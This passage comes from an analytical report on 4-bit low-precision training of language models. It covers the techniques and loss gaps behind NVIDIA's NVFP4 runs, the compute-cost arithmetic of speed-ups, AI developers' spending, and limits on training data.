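loss = n/N^α + d/D^β + ε + k × D^β/N^α

The first three terms are an ordinary scaling law, in which loss falls as parameters N and tokens D increase. The last term is the loss added by rounding. It grows with the amount of data, and its coefficient k is larger for shorter formats and for larger blocks of numbers sharing a scale. Beyond some number of tokens, rounding adds more loss than training on more text removes, so the total loss starts to rise. For a model with 1 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues estimate that this happens at 1,730 trillion tokens in BF16, 27 trillion in FP8 and 0.4 trillion in FP4.

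Later runs contradict the 4-bit figure. In the equation, the critical dataset size grows as N^(α/2β), which is roughly the square root of the parameter count N if the two exponents are similar. A 12-billion-parameter model would reach its limit at about 1.4 trillion tokens. NVIDIA trained a model of that size in 4 bits on 10 trillion tokens, and its loss stayed close to the FP8 model's throughout. Sun and colleagues had fitted their equation to models with at most 679 million parameters, trained on at most 100 billion tokens and without most of the corrections NVIDIA used.

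Their estimate of the best precision has held up better. They expected it to rise slowly with the compute budget but stay between 4 and 8 bits from 10^21 to 10^31 operations.

### NVIDIA's 4-bit method

NVIDIA's researchers combined four techniques. When they removed any one of them partway through training the 12-billion-parameter model, its loss got worse.

The 12-billion-parameter model was trained with its most sensitive layers in BF16, namely those in the first two and last eight of its 62 blocks. This was cautious, since training remained stable with only the last four blocks in higher precision. The last layers are the most sensitive because rounding causes larger errors in their weight gradients.

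The researchers also spread out extreme values before rounding, because one very large number forces its whole block to use a large scale, which rounds the small numbers beside it to 0. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, traced some of these outliers to attention. Giving an uninformative word almost no weight requires a score far below the others, and therefore a wide range of values. The outliers move between channels early in training and later settle in a few fixed ones.

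A Hadamard transform mixes the numbers in a group by adding and subtracting them. Take the four numbers 6, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.4. Adding all four and halving the result gives 3. Three other combinations of plus and minus signs give 3.2, 3.2 and 2.6. The largest number was 30 times the smallest in magnitude and is now only 1.2 times. The transform doesn't change the product of two matrices if the program applies it to both, because the two copies cancel:

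(AH)(HᵀB) = AB

Here H is the Hadamard matrix. NVIDIA used a 16-by-16 version, randomised by flipping signs, and applied it only to the weight-gradient multiplication. In a smaller model, applying it to the other two multiplications made the results worse, probably because mixing the numbers added more rounding error than it removed. But in Hu's tests of an 8-billion-parameter model, adding the transform cut the loss gap of an MXFP4 method from 6.5% to 2.1%.

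Two-dimensional scaling gives each weight the same rounded value in the forward and backward passes. The two passes need blocks that run in different directions, so a weight of 1.4 might become 1.125 in a row block that also contains 3.4, as in the earlier example, but 1.41 in a column block where it is the largest value. The backward pass would then compute gradients for a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction. NVIDIA avoided this by giving each square of 16 × 16 weights a single scale.

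Rahimifar, Darabi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable FP4 Training via Transposition-Invariant Block Quantization*, tested a similar idea with 32 × 32 squares. Their 1-billion-parameter model finished with a gap of about 1.1%, compared with around 2% for competing methods.

Finally, the program rounds gradients up or down at random, which is called stochastic rounding. A scaled gradient of 2.2 lies between the 4-bit values 2 and 3. Rounding to the nearest value always gives 2, so the program would lose 0.2 each time. Stochastic rounding gives 3 with a probability of 20% and 2 otherwise, so the average is 2.2. Each error can be larger, however, and training broke down when the researchers rounded weights or activations this way in a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

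### The 12-billion-parameter test

For comparison, NVIDIA also trained the 12-billion-parameter model in FP8. The gap between the 4-bit and FP8 models' losses stayed below 1% for the first 8 trillion tokens. NVIDIA then began to lower the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and the gap widened to slightly above 1.5%.

The two models' test scores were much closer than that gap might suggest.

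| Test | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions in many subjects) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| MMLU (an easier version) | 77.36 | 76.57 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 59.93 | 57.43 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 59.11 | 55.91 |

The 4-bit version of the 12-billion-parameter model scored lower on both coding tests, by an average of about 3 points, or 4.8%. The researchers suspected noise, because the MBPP+ score fell at the last evaluation. That is plausible, since coding scores varied by roughly 6% from run to run when Agrusa and colleagues trained smaller models three times each with the same 4-bit method in October 2026.

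But because of the same noise, similar benchmark scores are weak evidence of equal quality. Agrusa and colleagues found that loss varied by less than 0.07% between repeated runs, so measuring loss can reveal a 1% difference that most benchmarks would miss. NVIDIA also ran both finished models in BF16 for these tests, which may have hidden some of the harm from using 4-bit numbers in the forward pass.

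### Improvements since 2025

Agrusa and colleagues compared several 4-bit methods on an 8-billion-parameter model and on a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. They combined the best parts into a method called Mosaic. After 1 trillion training tokens, Mosaic's gap to BF16 was just under 1.2% for the smaller model and 0.81% for the larger one. The gaps for NVIDIA's 2025 method were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points larger.

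Four Over Six, one of Mosaic's techniques, chooses between two scales for each block, mapping the block's largest number to either 6, as NVFP4 usually does, or 4. The 4-bit format has no value between 4 and 6, so mapping to 4 can reduce the error. For the block 0.2, −0.9, 1.4 and 3.4, the usual scale gives a total error of 0.44. Mapping 3.4 to roughly 4 gives a scale of 0.875 and a total error of 0.41. The largest gain came from combining Four Over Six in the backward pass with a more accurate way of keeping gradients unbiased.

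Mosaic scales weights in finer, one-dimensional blocks instead of two-dimensional ones, and rounds the already rounded weights again for the backward pass. This improved the loss, so square blocks aren't the only way to keep the forward and backward passes reasonably consistent.

No combination of these techniques removed the need for some BF16 layers. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in 4 bits, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) uses 4-bit numbers for attention and the optimizer as well as the linear layers, and reports a gap of only 0.84% for a 3-billion-parameter model. That run stopped at 64 billion tokens, well before the larger model's training broke down.

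Short tests can also rank training methods incorrectly. Agrusa and colleagues found that weaker methods often looked better at first, and that the order settled only well after 150 billion tokens. At the BF16 prices used earlier, training an 8-billion-parameter model costs about $22,000 per method for 150 billion tokens and about $145,000 for a trillion. A university could pay for a few such tests, but it would probably rely on methods that NVIDIA and others publish.

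Another source of error is weights that switch back and forth between two rounded values. If a master weight moves from 2.49 to 2.51, its 4-bit copy jumps from 2 to 3, and a tiny update in the other direction sends it back. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), at the chip company AMD, addressed this in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*. Every 200 steps, their program checks whether each rounded weight has moved more than four times as far as its master weight. If it has, the program resets the master weight to the current rounded value. In a 20-billion-parameter model, this halved the gap in loss from 0.0135 to 0.0067, or from 0.4% to 0.2%. The experiment simulated 4-bit arithmetic and covered only about 2 billion tokens.

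### Nemotron 3 Ultra

The largest published test is NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. NVIDIA pretrained it in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens, which took 6.6 yottaFLOP by the usual rule. That is about nine times the compute of the 12-billion-parameter run, but less than a frontier model takes. NVIDIA kept the last 15% of the network, attention's linear layers and several other parts in higher precision.

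A second full run in BF16 would have been very expensive, so NVIDIA used shorter runs to estimate the difference in loss between 4-bit and BF16 training. The engineers took copies of the model saved after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens of the 4-bit run, switched everything to BF16, and trained each copy for another 74 billion tokens. They then compared each copy's loss with that of the 4-bit run over the same stretch.

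| Branch begins at | Gap over the first 5 billion tokens | Gap over the last 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion tokens | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.28% | 0.34% |
| 16 trillion tokens | 0.25% | 0.03% |

The average gap was below 0.4%, less than NVIDIA had measured on smaller models in the same family. It also hardly changed between 5 and 16 trillion tokens, whereas in Sun and colleagues' equation the harm from rounding grows steadily with data.

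This method probably understates the gap somewhat. The gap between the 4-bit run and the branches from 5 and 10 trillion tokens was still widening when the branches ended, and a model that has spent trillions of tokens in 4 bits may not fully recover in 74 billion. The branches also seem to come from before NVIDIA lowered the learning rate, and the 12-billion-parameter model's gap grew from less than 1% to more than 1.5% as the rate fell. Both versions were getting worse by the time the gap was 0.03%, so that figure isn't evidence of better quality.

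Training had become unstable twice. After about 8 trillion tokens the loss began to rise, and NVIDIA traced the problem to adding up some gradients in BF16 instead of FP32, a change meant to speed up communication between chips. The precision error was in this 16-bit sum, not in the 4-bit multiplications. Ultra also learns to predict tokens further ahead, using two extra modules whose gradients count for only 5% each. BF16 lost these small contributions, just as it can lose small weight updates. NVIDIA fixed the problem by returning to an earlier copy of the model and using FP32.

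The loss rose again at around 16 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA never found the cause. Switching everything to BF16 did not stop the rise. The engineers went back to the 15-trillion-token point, began lowering the learning rate immediately, and ended the run at 20 trillion tokens, sooner than planned.

4-bit training may still have played a part. The BF16 branch started from weights already trained in 4-bit for 16 trillion tokens, and values in the model's early layers had been growing abnormally since about 7.5 trillion. Only a run in BF16 from the start could settle this. For a smaller developer, this kind of failure could matter more than a loss gap of 0.4%. Repeating 1 trillion tokens of Ultra's training would cost about $1 million at the BF16 prices used earlier.

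Ultra nevertheless scored 79.1 on MMLU-Pro after pretraining alone, compared with 69.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K2. The two companies used different data and model designs, so the comparison shows only that 4-bit pretraining can produce a strong model.

### Whether larger runs need more bits

The answer affects who benefits. If larger runs need higher precision, frontier developers would get less out of 4-bit training than followers would.

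Most direct measurements suggest that the gap shrinks with model size. Rahimifar and colleagues found gaps of 1.1% at 1 billion parameters, 0.9% at 7 billion and 0.8% at 30 billion, although they only simulated 4-bit arithmetic. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that the gap fell with compute across models with 10 million to 324 million parameters, but did not disappear. Ultra's small gap fits this pattern.

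*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) concludes from theory that the best precision rises with the compute budget, contrary to Kumar and colleagues. It also recommends using 4 bits in the backward pass first and keeping higher precision for the forward pass. In *Where, When, and How Many Bits?*, Wang and Mahoney (2026) proved that in a simple two-layer linear model with stochastic rounding, the number of bits has to grow with the logarithm of the model's width to keep the harm from rounding at a fixed share of the model's error. With the values they used in their simulations, the backward pass needs about one more bit each time the width grows 16-fold.

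In a two-layer linear model, whether the forward or backward pass needs more bits depends on which weights the developer keeps. Rounding in the forward pass does more harm if the developer keeps the final weights, and extra precision then helps most late in training. If the developer averages the weights over the whole run, rounding in the backward pass does more harm. Developers do average weights in practice, as NVIDIA did when it merged copies of Ultra from across 500 billion tokens of training. But Ultra is far more complex than a two-layer linear model, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis to test than as advice.

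The measurements and the theory don't necessarily conflict, because the gap can shrink as a percentage of total loss while the compute needed to make up for it grows. Returns to compute diminish, so closing even a small gap takes a lot of compute when a model is near the lowest possible loss.

### What a loss gap costs in compute

Suppose a model trained in BF16 has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is irreducible. A 4-bit model with a 0.4% gap has a loss of 2.008, so its reducible loss is 0.308 instead of 0.300. If reducible loss falls as compute^−0.15, the 4-bit model needs

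(0.308 ÷ 0.300)^(1/0.15) ≈ 1.19

times as much compute to catch up, or 19% more. In general, if g is the gap, r is the reducible share of the loss and β is the exponent, the extra compute is

(1 + g/r)^(1/β) − 1

In the example, r is 15%. Nobody knows the true share for a model such as Ultra. Its training loss was about 1.1 for much of the run, so the floor for its data and tokenizer cannot be 1.7. The table shows how the result changes with r when β stays at 0.15.

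| Loss gap | r = 25% | r = 15% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11% | 19% | 30% |
| 0.8% | 23% | 41% | 67% |
| 1.5% | 47% | 89% | 154% |

The exponent β matters about as much. With r at 15%, closing a 0.4% gap takes 14% more compute if β is 0.2 and 30% more if it is 0.1.

Two experiments measured directly how much extra training makes up for lower precision. In NVIDIA's test, the loss gap was about 2.5% for MXFP4 and 1.5% for NVFP4, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. At that rate, closing a gap of 0.4% would take 13% more tokens and closing a gap of 1.5% would take 59% more, somewhat less than the formula gives with r at 15%. In AMD's test, MXFP4 took 20% more steps than BF16 to reach a target loss when the gap was about 0.4%, and 5% more when it was 0.2%. These figures are coarse because Wang and colleagues checked the loss only every 768 steps, and reaching the target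 one check later added 5%.

If a low-precision model ends with a higher loss, the extra compute needed to close the gap can cancel the time saved. Hu's tests are useful here because he measured both speed and loss for the same methods. His BF16 model ended with a loss of 2.365 after 160 billion tokens. The last column below is the speed-up divided by the extra compute needed to match that loss, assuming a loss floor of 1.7 and a scaling exponent of 0.15.

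| Method | Speed-up over BF16 | Loss gap | Extra compute | Net speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, last 4 layers in BF16 | 1.44 | 0.87% | 23% | 1.18 |
| NVFP4 in all layers | 1.47 | 1.34% | 36% | 1.08 |
| Fastest MXFP4 code | 2.01 | 6.53% | 303% | 0.50 |

The method that runs fastest gives the worst result, taking twice as long as BF16 to reach the same quality. Keeping four layers in BF16 slows training by 2%, but improves quality by more than enough to make up for the lost speed. Hu's losses come from a single batch of text at the end of each run, so small differences between methods may be noise.

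Four-bit training also has to beat 8-bit training, which is a harder test than beating BF16. NVIDIA's speed-ups are 1.59 for NVFP4 and 1.32 for MXFP8, so going from 8 bits to 4 adds a factor of only 1.2. With r at 15%, a gap of just over 0.4% relative to 8-bit training would cancel that gain. Ultra's gap is slightly smaller, and a developer with a similar gap might save little on pretraining by choosing 4 bits over 8, unless newer chips or better software increase the difference in speed.

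### Finishing in higher precision

Developers can avoid most of this drop in quality by training in 4 bits for most of the run and switching to BF16 near the end. When NVIDIA's researchers switched the 12-billion-parameter model after 8.2 trillion tokens, for the last 18% of training, its loss matched the FP8 model's. Switching only the forward pass cut the gap in loss from 1.5% to 0.5%, but switching only the backward pass didn't help. Most of the gap therefore comes from rounding in the forward pass, which agrees with the recommendation in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*.

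The forward pass is about a third of the arithmetic, so using BF16 there for the last 18% of training affects only 6% of the total. The next table combines these results with the 1.59-fold speed-up from the 8-billion-parameter model, assuming no gap for FP8 and using the 15% reducible share.

| Last 18% of training | Speed-up over BF16 | Remaining gap | Net speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 throughout | 1.59 | 1.5% | 0.84 |
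| Forward pass in BF16 | 1.54 | 0.5% | 1.23 |
| Both passes in BF16 | 1.44 | about 0 | 1.44 |

Under these assumptions, staying in 4 bits to the end would be slower than using BF16 from the start, after accounting for quality. Switching both passes out of 4 bits before the end keeps most of the speed-up and removes the gap.

The timing of the switch to BF16 matters because the weights need time to adjust. When the researchers used BF16 only at the very end, for less than 1% of the 10 trillion training tokens, the loss improved a good deal but didn't fully recover, probably because the learning rate was by then too low to move the weights far. They recommend switching shortly before the learning rate starts to fall.

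A developer could also finish the run in MXFP8, which NVIDIA's researchers suggest but did not test. At the speeds measured on the 8-billion-parameter model, the whole run would be 1.53 times as fast as one in BF16. If the loss recovered as well as it did in BF16, this would be the best result, and it would need no chips beyond those the developer already had for the 4-bit part.

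## How much of a developer's spending the saving reaches

A training run that finishes 1.5 times as fast costs a third less. How much this helps a company depends on how much of its budget goes to such runs, and on whether low-precision formats also lower its other costs.

### What developers pay for

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated the full cost of developing OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. They counted experiments and failed attempts as well as the final training run, which produces the released model. Computing hardware accounted for 47% to 64% of the cost, staff for 29% to 49%, and energy for 2% to 6%.

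The staff figures are rough. Cottier and colleagues started from the number of contributors each developer named (284 for GPT-4) and had to guess how much of their time the project took. Much of the pay was in company stock, and without it staff make up a third or less of the total cost. The totals also leave out the cost of data and of the buildings that house the chips.

Low precision saves little money on energy because energy is a small part of the total cost. Patel and Nishball's estimate for GPT-3 implied that FP8 used 32% less energy than BF16, which would lower the total cost of developing these models by at most 2%. Getting enough power can be harder than paying for it. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), Cottier and colleagues' summary of the same study, estimates that Gemini Ultra needed 35 megawatts.

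Hardware costs far more than energy, and a shorter run saves on all of it by freeing the equipment sooner. Chips made up 44% of the average final training run's hardware and energy cost, the rest of the server 29% and the network between servers 17%.

Epoch AI has compiled newer figures for Anthropic and for two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Z.ai. R&D compute is all the computing a company uses for research and development, including final training runs. Serving means running finished models for customers.

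| Spending in millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Serving | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), with everything else | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Everything else | | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The two Chinese companies published their accounts when they listed on the stock market in January 2026. The Anthropic column is based on press reports, and Epoch AI calls it somewhat speculative. Excluding serving costs, R&D compute was 59% of spending at Anthropic, 51% at MiniMax and 60% at Z.ai. These shares are close to those Cottier and colleagues found for the older models, so computing and other costs seem to have grown at roughly the same pace.

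Anthropic disclosed its spending in documents it filed with the American securities regulator before selling shares. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure (吕, 2026, *Anthropic更新招股书*). That was 56% of the $17.5 billion in operating expenses reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. In the first half of the year, it spent $8.9 billion on compute, less than a third of it to serve customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

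### Final runs as a share of research computing

Developers use most of their R&D compute for work other than the final training runs of released models, such as testing ideas at small scale, generating synthetic data and training models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of their R&D compute three companies used for final runs.

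| Company and period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total R&D compute from the stock-market documents and estimated the final runs with the same formula as in the cost examples above. They assumed utilisation of roughly 15% to 35% in pretraining and prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. They matched each year of spending with the models released one quarter later, because companies pay for training some months before a release. The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI.

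MiniMax's share, 22.6%, is the least certain. About $18 million of its training cost is for one video model, Hailuo 02, and the plausible range for that model is $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share drops to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Epoch AI's two analyses also differ slightly, with one putting MiniMax's R&D compute at $141 million for twelve months and the other at $142 million for the last nine of those months. If the nine-month figure is correct, the twelve-month figure is too low and the 22.6% share is too high.

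All three figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers fix bugs or wait for the next job.

Multiplying these shares by the R&D share of total spending gives the part of the budget that a cheaper final run can affect, about 10% at MiniMax and 7% at Z.ai. Nobody has published the figure for Anthropic, but if its final runs took the same share of R&D compute as OpenAI's, they would be about 4% of its spending.

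A follower might be able to skip many experiments because it can see which ideas worked for OpenAI. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax may also have had unusual help. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Epoch AI concludes from both companies' spending that copying hasn't removed the need for costly experiments. It adds that large developers also copy small ones.

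The more a follower can copy from competitors, the larger the share of its budget that goes to final training runs, which low precision makes cheaper. But the copying saves more than low precision does. Suppose a company with a $100 million budget divides it as MiniMax does, with $10 million for final runs and $35 million for other research computing. Making the final runs 1.59 times as fast would save $3.8 million, while learning enough from competitors to halve its experiments would save $17.5 million.

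### Other bills that low precision can lower

Low precision can speed up experiments too, but probably by less, because many of them use small models. A developer also has to run extra experiments on a new number format before trusting it in a long training run.

Faster arithmetic does not reduce the time chips sit idle. If a company's research chips are idle for 30% of the time it pays for, and low precision makes the remaining 70% run 1.59 times as fast, the work takes 30 + 70 ÷ 1.59 = 74% of the original time. The saving is 26%, compared with 37% if the chips were never idle.

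Generating attempts for reinforcement learning is probably a better target for low precision, given the 20% gain for Inkling 2 Small. Denain and Wu count a model's own reinforcement learning as part of its final run, so the saving applies to that small share of spending as well as to experiments. Generating synthetic data is the same kind of work, so it should benefit too.

Serving a model is cheaper at 8 or 4 bits, but a developer can get most of that saving without low-precision training, by training in BF16 and converting the finished model. Training in the serving format avoids the conversion and may preserve quality better, which has some value for a company with a large serving bill.

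Low-precision training doesn't reduce what a developer pays for staff, for data, or for chips it has already reserved. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its cloud commitments remain. If a run finishes early under such a commitment, the developer gets spare chip time but no refund.

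A company that also rents compute at short notice can use a speed-up to rent less, starting with the most expensive hours. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the filing, which attributes the quarter's loss primarily to this kind of renting and to $2 billion of charges for matching donations. If two thirds of the $9.86 billion compute bill went to R&D, all of it in BF16, making that work 1.21 times as fast would free about $1.1 billion of compute in a quarter, twice the operating loss.

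### A $100 million budget

The table applies three speed-ups to a $100 million budget divided like MiniMax's: 1.21× (Tao and colleagues' measurement in MXFP8), 1.59× (NVIDIA's figure for NVFP4) and 2× (reached by Hu's fastest code). A speed-up of m saves a fraction 1 − 1/m of the spending it affects.

| What low precision speeds up | Spending affected | Saved at 1.21 | Saved at 1.59 | Saved at 2 |
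|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs only | $10.2 million | $1.8 million | $3.8 million | $5.1 million |
| All R&D compute | $45.2 million | $7.8 million | $16.8 million | $22.6 million |
| All compute, including serving | $57.3 million | $9.9 million | $21.3 million | $28.7 million |

Experiments gain something from low precision, but less than a large run does, so a realistic figure at 1.59 lies between the top and middle rows, from $4 million to $17 million. The bottom row includes savings on serving that the company could get without changing how it trains.

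The other two companies' budgets lead to similar results. At a factor of 1.59, Z.ai would save 2.7% of its budget if the saving applied only to final runs, and 22% if it applied to all R&D compute. Anthropic would save 1.5% and 16%, assuming its final runs take the same share as OpenAI's.

The right-hand column is closer to a limit than a forecast, since Hu's fastest method lost so much quality that making up the loss would have taken more time than the method saved. The table also assumes that the company starts from BF16, but MiniMax had already trained its M2 model in FP8. The 1.21 column applies to a company already training in FP8, because NVIDIA's figures imply that going from 8 bits to 4 adds a factor of only about 1.2.

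Some organisations save a larger share of their spending. Suppose a company with an unusual dataset has $20 million, follows a published recipe and spends $15 million renting chips for a single training run. A speed-up of 1.59 saves it $5.6 million, or 28% of its total spending. This is the kind of customer NVIDIA has in mind when it talks about mid-sized enterprises. The hopeful view is about right for such a company, because it isn't trying to find out what works at the frontier, the work that used most of OpenAI's research compute.

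### Months of growth

Reaching the current frontier is harder because its cost keeps rising. Cottier and colleagues looked at models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. From 2016 to 2023, the cost of the final run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If costs grow by a factor g each year, a speed-up of m is worth

12 × ln(m) ÷ ln(g)

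months of growth. At 2.4 a year, a 1.21-fold saving makes up for 2.6 months and a twofold saving for 9.5 months.

The latest estimates suggest that costs have grown somewhat more slowly than 2.4 times a year. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4's final run at $40 million, so the record would now be around $400 million. A tenfold rise between March 2023 and July 2026 is a factor of 2.0 a year; at 2.4, the cost would have reached about $740 million.

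The true record may well be higher, because the chart includes only models for which Epoch AI has a cost estimate, and the largest developers disclose little about their newest ones. Their overall spending on compute has grown faster. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth at a factor of 4 a year for Anthropic and 3 for OpenAI. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. These budgets include serving models to users, so training costs are probably rising more slowly.

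| Yearly growth | Based on | Months gained at 1.21 | At 1.59 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Most expensive run, 2023 to 2026 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 12 |
| 2.4 | Final runs of leading models, 2016 to 2023 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 9.5 |
| 3 | OpenAI's compute spending | 2.1 | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| 4 | Anthropic's compute spending | 1.7 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

A developer with $300 million cannot afford a frontier run that costs $400 million. A 1.59-fold speed-up lowers the cost to $252 million, which the developer can afford. If the cost of a frontier run grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, it passes $300 million after about 2.4 months, and the developer can no longer afford it unless its budget has grown. After 6.4 months the cost is back at $400 million. If frontier developers use the same format to train larger models for the same money, a frontier run never costs less than $400 million, and the speed-up does not bring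 it within the developer's $300 million budget.

Between 2016 and 2023, chips gained fast 16-bit arithmetic, a bigger change than most of the speed-ups now available, but the cost of training leading models still rose by a factor of 2.4 a year.

For a developer that only wants to match last year's best model, the target stands still and the saving doesn't expire.

### The price of a run and the price of a cluster

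Every cost given so far for a final run is based on the assumption that someone else will use the chips before and after it. Cottier and colleagues count only the value the hardware loses during the run as its hardware cost. They assume that chips lose about 28% of their value in a year because better ones keep coming out. A 90-day run on a $100 million cluster therefore costs about $8 million, plus energy. If low precision shortens the run to 57 days, that cost falls to $5 million, but the company that bought the cluster has still spent $100 million.

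Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, twenty times the $40 million cost of the final training run.

Low precision can also lower the purchase price of a cluster if the developer keeps the original schedule and buys fewer chips. With a speed-up of 1.59, a cluster costing about $500 million could have trained GPT-4 in the same time as the $800 million one. The fixed memory needs described earlier wouldn't prevent this, since clusters of this size have far more memory than one copy of the model needs. The percentage saved is the same for the cluster as for the run, but the remaining cost of the cluster is twenty times that of the run.

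Today's clusters cost far more. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Even Anthropic doesn't pay for everything up front. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that outside partners will secure the land, power and buildings for Anthropic's new data centres, and that Anthropic will lease the computing from them for $125.2 billion over five years.

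According to Nolan, Anthropic's updated filing of November 2026 shows total commitments of about $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure, compared with revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter. 吕 adds that about half falls due by the end of 2030, and that $213.8 billion is conditional or can be terminated, for example if a partner fails to find financing. About $70 billion is due within twelve months, as Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) also reports. That would pay for about 175 training runs at $400 million each, although much of it will go to experiments and to serving customers.

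Anthropic's compute bill rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $9.86 billion in the third. That is a factor of 1.76, more than the 1.59 that NVIDIA got from moving a model from 16 bits to 4. Part of the increase came from higher prices rather than more computing.

A smaller developer can rent a cluster instead of buying one. Cottier and colleagues found that, at cloud prices, a run cost about twice as much on average as it would on the developer's own hardware. They think this overstates what large developers pay, because those companies negotiate private deals. At that ratio, renting the chips for GPT-4's final run would have cost about $80 million, a tenth of the price of the hardware. A 1.59-fold speed-up would have cut that to $50 million. But renting requires a provider with thousands of connected chips free for a few months, and short contracts are expensive even for the largest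 customers. Anthropic says that its short-term compute currently costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year agreements, which a company renting chips for a single run would not have.

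## Data as a barrier when computing gets cheaper

A company that can afford the chips to train a strong model also needs training data. Pretraining takes trillions of tokens of text, most of which developers collect from the web without paying. Reinforcement learning takes far less material, but much of it is written specially, and a single task can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Some organisations that could afford the computing if it got cheaper might therefore still be unable to afford the data.

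### How much text is left

Nemotron 3 Ultra trained on 20 trillion tokens, and other recent open models have used more than 32 trillion. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much public text there is to draw on. In the 2024 revision of the paper, they started from the size of Google's index:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes of text ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

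The paper's own median is 510 trillion because it combines a range of values for each number. The 95% interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, so the total is very uncertain.

Much of this text is too low in quality to help a model. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it without losing much performance, and that training on the same text several times can be as useful as having up to five times as much text. They estimated an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, where they work, says this is much higher than their original estimate because carefully filtered web text proved very effective and training on the same text repeatedly proved to work.

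The largest training datasets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion tokens in 2028, although Villalobos and colleagues give a range from 2026 to 2032. The training datasets of the open models above are well below this trend, which reaches 58 trillion tokens in 2026.

A developer also needs a lot of compute to use up the text. If it trains on D tokens at r tokens per active parameter, the rule of thumb for training compute becomes 6 × D² ÷ r. Villalobos and colleagues' projection implies a ratio of about 20. Ultra's ratio was 364, because a mixture-of-experts model has few active parameters for its size.

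| Tokens per active parameter | Compute to use 300 trillion tokens | Cost in BF16 | Cost with a 1.59-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27,000 yottaFLOP | $81 billion | $51 billion |
| 364 | 1,480 yottaFLOP | $4.5 billion | $2.8 billion |

No follower is close to spending even $2.8 billion on a training run. If a follower used all of a 1.59-fold speed-up to train a model like Ultra on more text, it would train on 32 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, and that much text exists.

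A shortage of training text would affect OpenAI before the developers behind it. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) argues that data is the real limit on AI in the long run, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that web data grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Once a frontier developer has used all the good text, more compute only allows repeated passes over it. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), up to four passes are almost as good as new text, after which the gains fall off quickly. Developers behind the frontier could still use more compute to train on new text, so a shortage might narrow the gap in pretraining. How much it narrows depends on whether the frontier developer can find or make other data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images and video are equivalent to another 1,650 trillion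 tokens.

### Text that anyone can download

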